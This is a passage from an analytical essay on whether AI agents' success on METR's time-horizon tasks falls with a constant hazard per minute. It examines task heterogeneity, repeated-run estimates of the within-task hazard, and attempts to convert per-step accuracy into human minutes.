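Ord's original paper pointed out that the human contractors' success falls even more slowly with task length than the agents' does. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then give 25% at 3 hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 fits this, giving 22% at 12 hours. It also implies that people's 80% horizon is only about 4 minutes, compared with 29 minutes under a constant hazard.

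Hamilton suggests that people are better than agents at correcting errors, so someone who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Ord raised the same possibility in 2025, and also suggested that the curve could reflect METR combining people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, weaker people would account for most of the initial drop in success as tasks get longer, while stronger people would keep the success rate up on long tasks.

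Pooling could explain the whole effect only if people differed greatly in reliability. If half of the contractors had a half-life of 27 minutes and the other half had one of 10 hours, together they would succeed on 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks, which matches the data. But a 22-fold difference is large for professionals from a single pool of contractors. Barry's estimate that 80% of attempts take between a third and three times the true length implies only a roughly ninefold range in speed. Reliability could vary more than speed, though, since an expert in machine learning might have little chance on a security task that a specialist would find routine.

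Kwa and colleagues offer a simpler reason to distrust the human curve. They paid contractors for up to 8 hours per task and would have expected a human horizon of about 8 hours, not 1.5. But the bonuses encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Others lacked the expertise or stopped for no clear reason.

Giving up could flatten the curve without any difference in skill. Suppose that people have a constant hazard with a half-life of 8 hours, and that 43% of attempts at every length end for reasons unrelated to the work. Without those failures, people would succeed on 88% of 1.5-hour tasks and 35% of 12-hour tasks. With them, the rates fall to 50% and 20%, close to what METR observed. Nobody has measured how many attempts ended this way, and the share must be much lower than 43% on the shortest tasks, where METR's staff succeeded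 in 236 of 249 attempts.

The scoring may also raise human success rates on long tasks. For the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Roughly half of such people would therefore pass, whatever their failure rate per minute.

An agent's curve comes from a single system, so differences in skill between people can't affect it, and the agent has no bonus to gain by moving on to another task. The gap between a κ of 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest agents may therefore reflect how METR recruited and paid its contractors, rather than people's greater ability to recover from mistakes. To separate these explanations, METR would need the same people to make repeated attempts at tasks of many lengths, with no reward for stopping early.

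## Can differences between tasks produce the logistic curve from constant error rates?

Hamilton's κ was below 1 for every model, and Ord concluded that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. But the success curves used to estimate κ average over many tasks of each length. If each task has a constant hazard but that constant differs between tasks, the average can still behave as if the hazard were falling. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length are called *task heterogeneity*.

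Suppose that 80% of the tasks at every length are hard for some agent, with a hazard of 6% per minute of human time, and that 20% are easy, with a hazard of 1% per minute. The numbers come from Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, whose example was people released from prison. The longer former prisoners have been free, the less likely they are to reoffend. This could happen without any individual changing, if some of them had reformed before release and others never would. For the agent, the same numbers give these results:

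| Task length (minutes) | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Hard tasks' share of successes | Hazard implied by the average, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 55% | 90% | 62% | 71% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 17% | 74% | 28% | 47% | 3.4% |
| 60 | 3% | 55% | 13% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 120 | 0.1% | 30% | 6% | 1% | 1.0% |

At 60 minutes, the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so making every task a minute longer causes few additional failures among them. Beyond that length, average success falls at almost the same rate as success on the easy tasks. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the agent's chance of failing in any given minute drops almost fivefold, although that chance stays constant within each task.

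Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give a general formula for this effect:

change in average hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of the hazards.

Both terms on the right refer only to the cases that have survived so far. In the example, the individual hazards don't change and their variance at the start is 0.0004, so the average hazard begins to fall by 0.04 percentage points per minute. Because a variance is never negative, mixing different tasks can only make the average hazard fall faster, or rise more slowly, than the hazards inside the tasks. It can even turn a rise into a fall. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population of two groups in which everyone's risk of death rises throughout life, yet the observed death rate drops for a while as the weaker group dies out.

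Demographers call an individual's unobserved susceptibility *frailty*, after a model that Vaupel, Manton and Stallard developed for life tables in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979). They found that standard life tables, which ignore differences in frailty, underestimate how fast individuals age. In a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord warns that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make a constant hazard look like a declining one. He doesn't return to this point in the later essay where he adopts a declining hazard.

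### From constant hazards to METR's curve

Two groups of tasks can't reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. On very long tasks, only the easy group would contribute successes, and the average would become an ordinary exponential. To avoid this, the hazards must extend all the way down to zero, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, had shown two years before he wrote about AI agents. (The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still.) If the hazards are equally likely to take any value between 0 and some maximum K, the average success rate is

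success = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

For long tasks, this is close to 1/(Kt), so doubling a task's length halves the success rate, as it does under the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

A different distribution of hazards gives that curve exactly at every length. Suppose that the hazard λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/T50. Small hazards are then the most common, and larger ones become steadily rarer, with density T50 × exp(−T50 × λ). An agent's success rate on tasks of length t is the average of exp(−λt) over this distribution:

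success = ∫ exp(−λt) × T50 × exp(−T50 × λ) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

The two exponentials multiply to exp(−λ(T50 + t)), whose integral is 1/(T50 + t). Therefore

success = T50 / (T50 + t) = 1 / (1 + t/T50).

This is METR's curve with β = 1. Every task in the derivation has a constant hazard, so the logistic shape comes entirely from differences between tasks.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the distribution implies a wide range of difficulty. The median task has a half-life of 60 minutes, so an hour of work on it halves the chance of success. The easiest tenth of tasks have half-lives above 6.6 hours, and the hardest tenth below 18 minutes. Among tasks that take people exactly an hour, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so a chance near 5% is as common as one near 50% or 95%.

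Tasks could differ in the number of steps per minute of human work. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on every task, and the number of steps per minute varies exponentially between tasks with a mean of 1.66, its success rate follows the logistic curve with a 50% horizon of one hour. METR's curve is therefore compatible with a single per-step error rate. It is also compatible with errors not compounding at all, since the rating model in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives the same equation without compounding.

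Nobody has measured how hazards vary between METR's tasks, and an exponential distribution is only one possibility. Vaupel and Missov give the result for a broader family, the gamma distributions, which they credit to Vaupel and colleagues. For a constant hazard within each task, it is

success = (1 + t/b)^(−a),

where b sets the time scale and a smaller value of a means greater differences between tasks. The exponential distribution is the case a = 1. As a grows, the tasks become more alike and the curve approaches a single exponential. The ratio of T80 to T50 is 0.28 when a is 2, 0.25 when a is 1 and 0.19 when a is one half. The last figure is about the ratio that Barry's shared-slope fit gave for all of METR's agents. A ratio below 0.32 therefore rules out a constant hazard that is the same for every task, but it is what one would expect from constant hazards that differ.

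### Which within-task hazards fit the same curve?

Zhao generalizes this argument with a model in which the chance of success on a given task is

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and Z is the task's frailty, a number that is higher for harder tasks. The distribution of Z is the same at every task length. The exponent k is the *within-task shape*. The hazard stays constant during the task if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1.

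Zhao's first result is that every log-logistic curve with β at or below 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves. The second concerns the other values of k. Some distribution of frailty will turn a within-task shape k into a log-logistic curve with slope β if, and only if,

k ≥ β.

The same condition holds for Weibull curves, with κ in place of β. A log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8 could come from tasks in which the hazard falls slightly (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish between them, because all three can produce exactly the same curve. Hamilton's estimates of κ, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, are therefore lower bounds on k, which might be well above 1. Zhao illustrated this by simulating tasks that all had constant hazards and fitting a Weibull curve to the results, which gave a κ of 0.53.

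Mixing tasks with different constant hazards can only lower the average hazard over the course of a task. A steep curve, with β above 1, is therefore more informative than a shallow one, because its average hazard rises at first and no mixture of constant hazards can produce that. If a published 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve through the two points has a β of 1 or less, and a mixture of constant hazards can explain it. Zhao estimated slopes slightly above 1 for o3 and GPT-5 on METR's original suite. If those estimates are accurate, then within this model the hazards of these two agents must rise during a task.

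A higher k can produce the same curve only if tasks of the same length differ more. When β and k are both 1, an agent has a better than 90% chance of success on a tenth of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and a worse than 10% chance on another tenth. When k is 2, these shares are 28% and 32%. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, but repeated runs on the same tasks would show that an agent with the higher k almost always completes or almost always fails far more of them.

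### What a second run adds

If an agent whose curve has a β of 1 is run twice on each of many tasks at its 50% horizon, the share of tasks on which both runs succeed depends on how the tasks differ. If the tasks were all alike, each run would independently have a 50% chance of success, and both would succeed on 1/4 of the tasks. If the agent always completed half of the tasks and never the other half, both runs would succeed on 1/2 of them. If each task had a constant hazard, and the hazards followed an exponential distribution across tasks, both runs would succeed on 1/3.

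To see where the 1/3 comes from, consider a task of length t with constant hazard λ. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−λt) × exp(−λt), or exp(−2λt). A single run has the same chance of success on a task with the same hazard and twice the length. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average over tasks. At T50, the chance that both runs succeed therefore equals the single-run success rate at twice T50, which is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3.

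For other within-task shapes, the second run is equivalent to a different increase in length. Zhao shows that

chance that both runs succeed at length t = single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t.

With a k of 2, requiring a second success is like making the task 41% longer. On a logarithmic time axis, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. The table shows the resulting chance that both runs succeed for an agent with a β of 0.8.

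| Task length | Success in a single run | Falling hazard, k = 0.8 | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Rising hazard, k = 2 | Each task always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T50/4 | 75% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 75% |
| T50 | 50% | 33% | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 × T50 | 25% | 14% | 16% | 20% | 25% |

The columns for k = 0.8 and k = 1 differ by only two to four percentage points, so detecting a slightly falling hazard would take a lot of data. A strongly rising hazard should be easier to detect.

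To estimate k from real runs, Zhao first fits the logistic curve to each model's single-run results. For each task, Zhao then counts the pairs of runs in which both succeeded. A model that succeeded in four of six runs on a task has 15 pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, or 40%. The estimate of 1/k is the distance the curve has to move left to match these pairs. A distance of 1 means a constant hazard. If the distance is smaller, repeated runs agree more often than they would under constant hazards, which implies a k above 1.

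On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. By a rough calculation with six runs per task and a β of 1, constant hazards predict 14% for each. With a k of 2, the predictions are 29% and 33%, much closer to the observed results. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that most sets of repeated runs are unanimous is similar evidence for agents in general.

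Unlike Ord's and Hamilton's fits, this method can also work without assuming a Weibull shape for the within-task hazard. Zhao proves that if a task's average hazard per minute never rises with length, the distance between the two curves is at least 1 everywhere. A distance reliably below 1 therefore rules out constant and steadily falling hazards of any form, as long as the rest of the model is correct.

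### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to the two sets of runs that METR has published, an older one from the original suite and a newer one from Time Horizon 1.1. The sets share 155 tasks and about 1,700 runs, so the newer one is not an independent replication. For each model, Zhao computed a 95% confidence interval for 1/k by resampling whole families of similar tasks, and repeated the analysis with different selections of tasks.

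None of the intervals lay entirely above 1 in more than 600 combinations of model and task selection. METR's data thus give no statistically reliable evidence that the hazard falls within tasks for any model. Hazards could still fall, since many of the intervals extend above 1. The combinations also reuse the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent tests would be.

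The next table counts the frontier models whose interval for 1/k lay entirely below 1, which indicates a hazard that rises within tasks. Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

| Runs included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human times from timed attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
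| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

In the older release, the estimates of 1/k for all five frontier models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) lie between 0.24 and 0.45. This corresponds to a k between about 2 and 4, which suggests a rising hazard. If k is 3, doubling a task's length multiplies its cumulative hazard by eight, so an agent with a 90% chance of success on one task would have a 43% chance on an equally hard task of twice the length.

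Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao discusses, fitted curves to the same data for the chance that four runs all succeed. Averaged over models, the 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for four successes than for one, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, but Merlet Echavarría used the ratio to measure reliability and drew no conclusion about hazards.

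The result for the newer release depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao used all the tasks, nine of the ten frontier models showed evidence of a rising hazard, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed completing. This may be partly because the restriction removes most of the tasks of eight hours or more, which leaves less data on the work that separates frontier models. But the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose human times were estimated.

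The combined figure is oddly lower than both of its parts, although the three medians are not fully comparable because the analysis of estimated times includes only 13 of the 20 models. A mixture of two kinds of task could cause this. METR relied on estimates mainly for long tasks, so the share of estimated tasks grows with length, and Zhao shows that a mix that changes with length can shift 1/k in either direction. In one artificial example with a true value of 0.5, such a mix produced estimates of 0.70 and 0.32. Errors in the human times could also be the cause, and Zhao couldn't determine which explanation is right.

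### What the estimate takes for granted

The method attributes agreement between runs to the difficulty of the task. Runs can also agree because they shared a server fault or because the model produces nearly the same output each time. This would lower 1/k and make a constant hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using pairs of runs from different batches, with a new batch beginning after a gap of at least an hour between start times. The results for all five frontier models in the older release still indicated a rising hazard. This check removes the effect of a fault confined to one batch, but not of anything that affects every batch.

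Zhao also tested whether pairs within a batch agreed more often than pairs from different batches, and found no clear evidence that they did. But simulations showed that this test would detect a modest excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. The correlation would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77 for the five older frontier models to have a constant hazard. That seems high, but the test can't exclude it, because the interval for the correlation in that group ran from −0.43 to 0.82.

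The distribution of difficulty per minute must also be the same for tasks of every length, and METR's mix of single actions and longer projects makes this doubtful. Leaving out the single actions changed none of the counts for frontier models. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for agents, which suggests that the longer tasks in that range are easier per minute. When Zhao used only tasks of at least eight minutes, four of the five older frontier models and nine of the ten newer ones still had intervals below 1. This restriction reduces the problem, but it still includes tasks of 8 to 30 minutes.

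Errors in human times probably make a rising hazard harder to find. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the errors flatten the single-run curve and increase the distance between the two curves. A rough correction reduces the median 1/k of the frontier models from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer one. If instead the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as might happen when an expert assigns a typical time to a whole class of tasks, the distance needs no correction.

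Dropping tasks that every model solves or that none does can also bias the estimate of 1/k, because these tasks provide much of the evidence about how much tasks differ, even though they don't distinguish one model from another. In an artificial example with a true 1/k of 1, dropping them raised the estimate to 1.69. Requiring a minimum number of runs could cause a similar bias if METR ran harder long tasks more often than others.

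The estimator also assumes that the single-run curve is logistic. When Zhao allowed any curve that falls with length, every interval contained 1, so the data were consistent with either direction. Under the model, sets of three runs should shift the curve by 1.58/k doublings, which gives a second estimate of k and a partial check on the model as a whole. The two estimates differed significantly for none of the older frontier models and one of the ten newer ones. Across the whole newer release, they differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models, more than chance would explain if the model were exactly right.

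Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. Readers need little trust in this process to accept that differences between tasks can hide a constant or rising hazard, since the claim follows from established results and anyone can verify the β = 1 case in a few lines. They need more trust to accept the estimates of k, which depend on many choices in the analysis and which no one else has yet published a replication of.

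### Is a long task a short task continued?

Even if every statistical assumption holds, a k above 1 describes a hazard that rises within a task only if the first 15 minutes of a one-hour task, for example, carry the same risk as an equally hard 15-minute task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. METR's data can't test it, because METR measures each task at a single length. The success rate on munge_data, which takes people 56 minutes, can't be used to work out how often agents get through its first 15 minutes.

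If the prefix assumption is right, agents become more likely to fail as they work. This would agree with the experiments in which a model has to search a growing list or keep its place in a lengthening text. Self-conditioning could increase that likelihood further on tasks where agents can recover from some of their errors.

If the assumption is wrong, k describes how difficulty grows from one task to another. A four-hour task may be harder than a one-hour task from its first minute, perhaps because the codebase is larger or the problem calls for a more specialized method. The risk could then stay constant throughout each run and still be higher on longer tasks. The same ambiguity arose with the shuffled chains of links. In the extreme case, an agent either has the skill a task requires or lacks it. Its repeated runs on a task would then always have the same result, and the estimate of k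 would be infinite even though no errors had accumulated.

This second reading fits METR's tasks at least as well as the first. The suite covers security, machine learning and ordinary programming, so an agent that is weak in particular subjects would have many tasks on which its runs all succeed or all fail. The second reading would also explain why models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

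To separate the two readings, Zhao proposes running agents many times on nested portions of the same task. Suppose an agent gets through the first hour of a four-hour task in 90% of runs. It should finish the whole task in 66% of runs if the hazard is constant within the task, but in only 19% if the hazard rises as it would with a k of 2. Because all the runs are on one task, differences between tasks couldn't affect the comparison.

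## Can deduction steps be converted into human minutes?

Suppose, setting aside the evidence against it, that a model had one constant error rate per step and an agent built on it had one constant hazard per human minute. To link the two, one would need to know how many steps the agent must get right for each minute that the task takes a person. Call this number m. The agent gets through a minute's worth of work with probability p^m, so its hazard per minute is

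λ = −m ln p.

At 99% accuracy and two steps per minute, the hazard is about 0.02 per minute and the 50% horizon is about 34 minutes.

A single model can't test this link, because some value of m will match any accuracy to any horizon. Several models can. Let D50 be the number of steps at which a model's success rate has fallen to one half, or ln 2/(−ln p). Dividing ln 2 by the hazard per minute gives

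T50 = D50 / m.

If m is the same for every model, a model that can do three times as many steps as another must have a horizon three times as long. The value of m must also be the same for short and long tasks. Otherwise, a success curve that is exponential in steps won't be exponential in minutes.

Sinha and colleagues argue that shrinking gains in per-step accuracy could sustain METR's trend. Their argument treats a horizon in minutes as a length in steps, which works only if the conversion rate between them, m, stays constant as models improve.

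### Three models with both measurements

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 were tested on both the running-sum task by Sinha and colleagues and METR's original suite. The running-sum result for each model is the longest sum it got right at least 80% of the time. If the error rate per step is constant, D50 is 3.106 times that length (ln 0.5/ln 0.8). GPT-5's D50 is then 2,176 × 3.106 = 6,759 steps. Its METR horizon is 138 minutes, so m is 6,759/138, or 49 steps per minute. The horizons in the table come from METR, with confidence intervals in brackets.

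| Model | Words summed at 80% success | Implied D50 | T50 in minutes | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 6,759 | 138 (68–281) | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1,342 | 75 (38–132) | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1,193 | 109 (48–235) | 11 |

The implied m varies by a factor of 4.5. Applying the m from Grok 4 to GPT-5 would give a predicted horizon of more than 10 hours, but METR measured 2.3 hours. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 also rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

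Three pairs are weak evidence, though. All three horizons lie between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. If GPT-5's true horizon were 281 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4's were 56, both would be inside their intervals and their ratio would be the 5 to 1 that the sums require. The ratio is probably more certain than this suggests, because the models attempted the same tasks and so some of their errors are shared. METR also published these figures before it corrected its fitting mistake.

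The choice of step makes at least as much difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on the same suite. In experiments by Chapra and colleagues, the model's half-length was about 9 steps when it updated a grid of numbers and 53 when it updated seven variables. These results give an m of 0.17 steps per minute for the grid and 0.95 for the variables. To forecast horizons from puzzles, a laboratory would first need to know which puzzle has steps like those in software work.

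The running sum is probably a poor task for converting steps into human minutes. If a person needs ten seconds to look up a number and add it, GPT-5's D50 corresponds to 19 hours of human work, eight times its horizon on METR's tasks. METR wouldn't count such a sum as a long task, since many people could each add up a part of it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn task can in theory be done in parallel. They consider progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because in real work both the number of actions and the accuracy of each can depend on the plan.

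### Do agents need the same number of steps?

Models can take very different numbers of steps on the same tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, counts each turn by the model as a step. The median run took 33 steps for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 160 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 166 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The human time is the same for all three, so m would differ by a factor of five.

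Astra scored 63.7 on this benchmark and Opus 67.3. If these were success rates and one wrong turn made a run fail, Astra's error rate would be 1.4% per turn and Opus's 0.25%, even though the two models are about equally good at the tasks. A more natural explanation for this gap is that Astra does more work in each turn. Within each model, the number of steps in a run had almost no correlation with the run's score (between −0.15 and +0.17). If errors compounded over turns, longer runs would tend to score worse.

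*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports a similar difference. Within 50 steps, GPT-6 Astra solved 22 of the 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, and no other model solved more than 10. METR says agents are fast partly because they take fewer actions than people, since they can often write code in one attempt and need to look up less. A new model could therefore have a longer horizon with the same error rate per step, because it needs fewer steps per task.

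The number of steps in a run is also a poor guide to the number a task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run is often a sign of errors. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. Dividing 98 by the task's human time would give an m that mostly counted actions with no lasting effect.

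Steps and human time tend to rise together. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, agents averaged 301 to 450 steps on 43% of the tasks that were hard for people and on 19% of the easy ones. But 44% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents. The paper concludes that trends in time horizons for software tasks "transfer only partially" to general computer use.

Similar evidence exists for deduction. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes a study in which de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' written reasoning with people's response times on seven kinds of task, including syllogisms and formal logic. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so human time accounts for 12% to 79% of the variation in reasoning length. But a correlation doesn't depend on scale, so both correlations could be 0.89 even if models wrote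 ten times as much per second of human response time on formal logic as on arithmetic.

The closest published comparison may be *Think Fast* (2026), which studies models answering without written reasoning. For each model and benchmark, it estimates one 50% horizon in human time and another in reasoning tokens. The horizons on individual benchmarks mostly lie within about a factor of ten of the model's overall horizon, and they tend to be longer on benchmarks with longer tasks. The paper describes this as consistent enough for a single horizon to be a useful summary. But a tenfold error is too large for converting deduction steps into human minutes. If the hazard is constant, an agent whose true horizon is a tenth of the estimate will succeed on 0.1% of the tasks where the estimate predicts 50% success.

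### Project Euler: problems with public solving times

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, by David Holmes and Johannes Schmitt, compares AI models' success rates and amount of work with human solving times. Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical programming problems, each with a single number as its answer, and lists the fastest solvers' times. Holmes and Schmitt used 50 problems from 2025 and 2026 and 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations, recorded by the MathArena project. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning effort, sometimes with extra software that lets it retry or divide up the problem. For each problem, they measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times.

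To test for exponential decay, they sorted the problems by human time into six equal groups, averaged each configuration's success rate within each group, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the averages. They required the line to start at 100% success at zero minutes. The median R² across 22 configurations was 0.92, which means the line accounted for 92% of the variation between the group averages. R² was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

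Grouping makes the fit look better than it is. Each of GPT-5.4's groups contains eight or nine problems, so averaging removes much of the difference between problems of similar length, and with only six points most smooth declines look fairly straight. Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop any group in which a configuration solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm. These groups usually contain the longest problems, where an exponential differs most from other candidate curves. GPT-5.4's R² fell from above 0.98 to between 0.85 and 0.89 with seven or eight groups, and its half-life varied from 3.8 to 5.0 hours depending on the number of groups.

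Holmes and Schmitt call the result encouraging but not decisive. They point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical shortcut, after which little work remains that could go wrong. A chain of similar inferences would be a better test.

They also fitted METR's logistic curve, and its horizons provide a check that doesn't depend on grouping. A constant hazard predicts a T80/T50 ratio of 0.32. GPT-5.4, with a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.35 hours, matches this almost exactly. But the ratio is 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.41 for GPT-5.2 and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their success rates stay high for longer and then drop faster than a constant hazard predicts. Mixing problems with different constant hazards can only lower the ratio, so it can't explain these higher ratios. The estimates are rough, since only three or four problems took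 people longer than the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

On METR's tasks, the same model, Opus 4.6, had a ratio between 0.10 and 0.19 in Barry's uncorrected fits, far below the ratio a constant hazard would give. The shape of an agent's success curve therefore seems to depend heavily on the tasks. A single value of m can't account for this, because changing m only stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis.

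The Project Euler data provide a second set of pairs. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fitted half-lives of 49, 23 and 7 minutes, and all three took the running-sum test. The implied values of m are 139, 52 and 52. The values for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match, as a fixed conversion requires, but GPT-5's is again much higher. (With the logistic horizons, the values are 201, 60 and 69.) For GPT-5 and Grok 4, m is also three to five times as high here as on METR's tasks.

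Part of that difference comes from whose solving times are used. When Holmes and Schmitt used only the fastest solver of each problem, GPT-5.4's 50% horizon was 2.7 hours. It rose to 7.2 hours with the ten fastest and 107 hours with the fifty fastest. They distrust the longest times because the site starts its clock when it publishes a problem, and many people begin later. But even going from one solver to ten multiplies the horizon by 2.7, with the same problems and model answers.

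### Fewer tokens per minute on longer problems

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that the effort AI systems spend searching for a proof grows faster with the proof's length than human effort does. Holmes and Schmitt tested this with the relation

tokens per success = a × t^b,

where t is human time and tokens per success means all the tokens a configuration generated on a problem, including those in failed attempts, divided by its number of correct answers. Gowers's suggestion implies a b above 1. They excluded one configuration that had attempted only the hardest problems, and found a b below 1 for 20 of the other 25. The five exceptions were all models with extra problem-solving software.

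For GPT-5.4, b was 0.64, so it used only 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. Tokens per human minute therefore fell by more than half. If a step is a token, m gets smaller as problems get longer.

This could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose that every token has the same small risk r of ruining the answer, and that a problem requires a × t^b tokens. Then

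success = exp(−r × a × t^b),

which is a Weibull curve in human time with κ = b. A model with a constant error rate per token would appear to become more reliable per human minute on longer problems, simply because it writes less per minute. The values of b for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.64 and 0.72) even fall within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for κ among the strongest agents on METR's tasks.

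This is only an illustration, and the Project Euler results don't follow it. The table compares the T80/T50 ratio each b would produce with the ratio from the fitted logistic curves.

| Model | b | Ratio with a constant hazard per token | Ratio from the fitted horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
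| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

All four models' success curves are much steeper than a constant risk per token would produce. If GPT-5.4's success rate falls exponentially with human time, its risk per token must more than double when a problem takes people ten times as long.

The estimates of b also depend on which problems they include. Holmes and Schmitt used only problems that a configuration solved in at least half its attempts, so b is weak evidence about harder ones. For GPT-5.4, lowering this threshold to a quarter raised b to 0.75, and raising it to three quarters lowered b to 0.51. Tokens per success equals the average attempt's length divided by the success rate. Since the success rate falls on longer problems, the length of an attempt must grow even more slowly than b indicates.

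Factors other than reasoning might also make b low. Models may waste tokens checking their answers to easy problems, which would flatten the curve. Or people may spend much of their time on long problems writing and debugging code, which models do quickly. The human minutes on the longest problems would then include a lot of work that takes a model few tokens.

### Minutes that add little difficulty

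In the flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's tasks, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the error rate per step is constant, equally difficult tasks must contain about the same number of steps, so the number of steps per human minute would have to fall almost fifteenfold over this range.

Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve improved predictions mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and made little difference for the strongest ones. They warn that there could also be stretches where difficulty flattens or steepens among tasks longer than those in the current suite.

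Tasks that take humans the same amount of time also differ in how many steps they contain or how hard those steps are. If every human minute contained the same number of equally hard steps, an agent would have the same chance of success on every one-hour task, and repeated runs on the same task would have the same outcome only as often as chance predicts. In METR's data, they have the same outcome far more often than that.

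A given suite could still have an average m, but that average would change with the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model's accuracy on deductions had changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A conversion based on the old suite would have needed opposite corrections for the two models.

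### The same comparison in other fields

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. On tasks that require using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a 100-minute horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes when navigating a website.

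These comparisons are rough. Many of the human times are estimates, and for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, Kwa and Cheng assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. But errors of a factor of two or three wouldn't remove a 40- to 100-fold gap.

The gap could come from a higher m, a lower p or both. Success rates can't distinguish them, because the hazard depends only on the product of m and −ln p. Some evidence suggests that p is lower. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Accuracy on deductions would not predict these errors, because logic puzzles involve no clicking. Kwa and Cheng doubt that clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, where models can read the structure of a web page as text.

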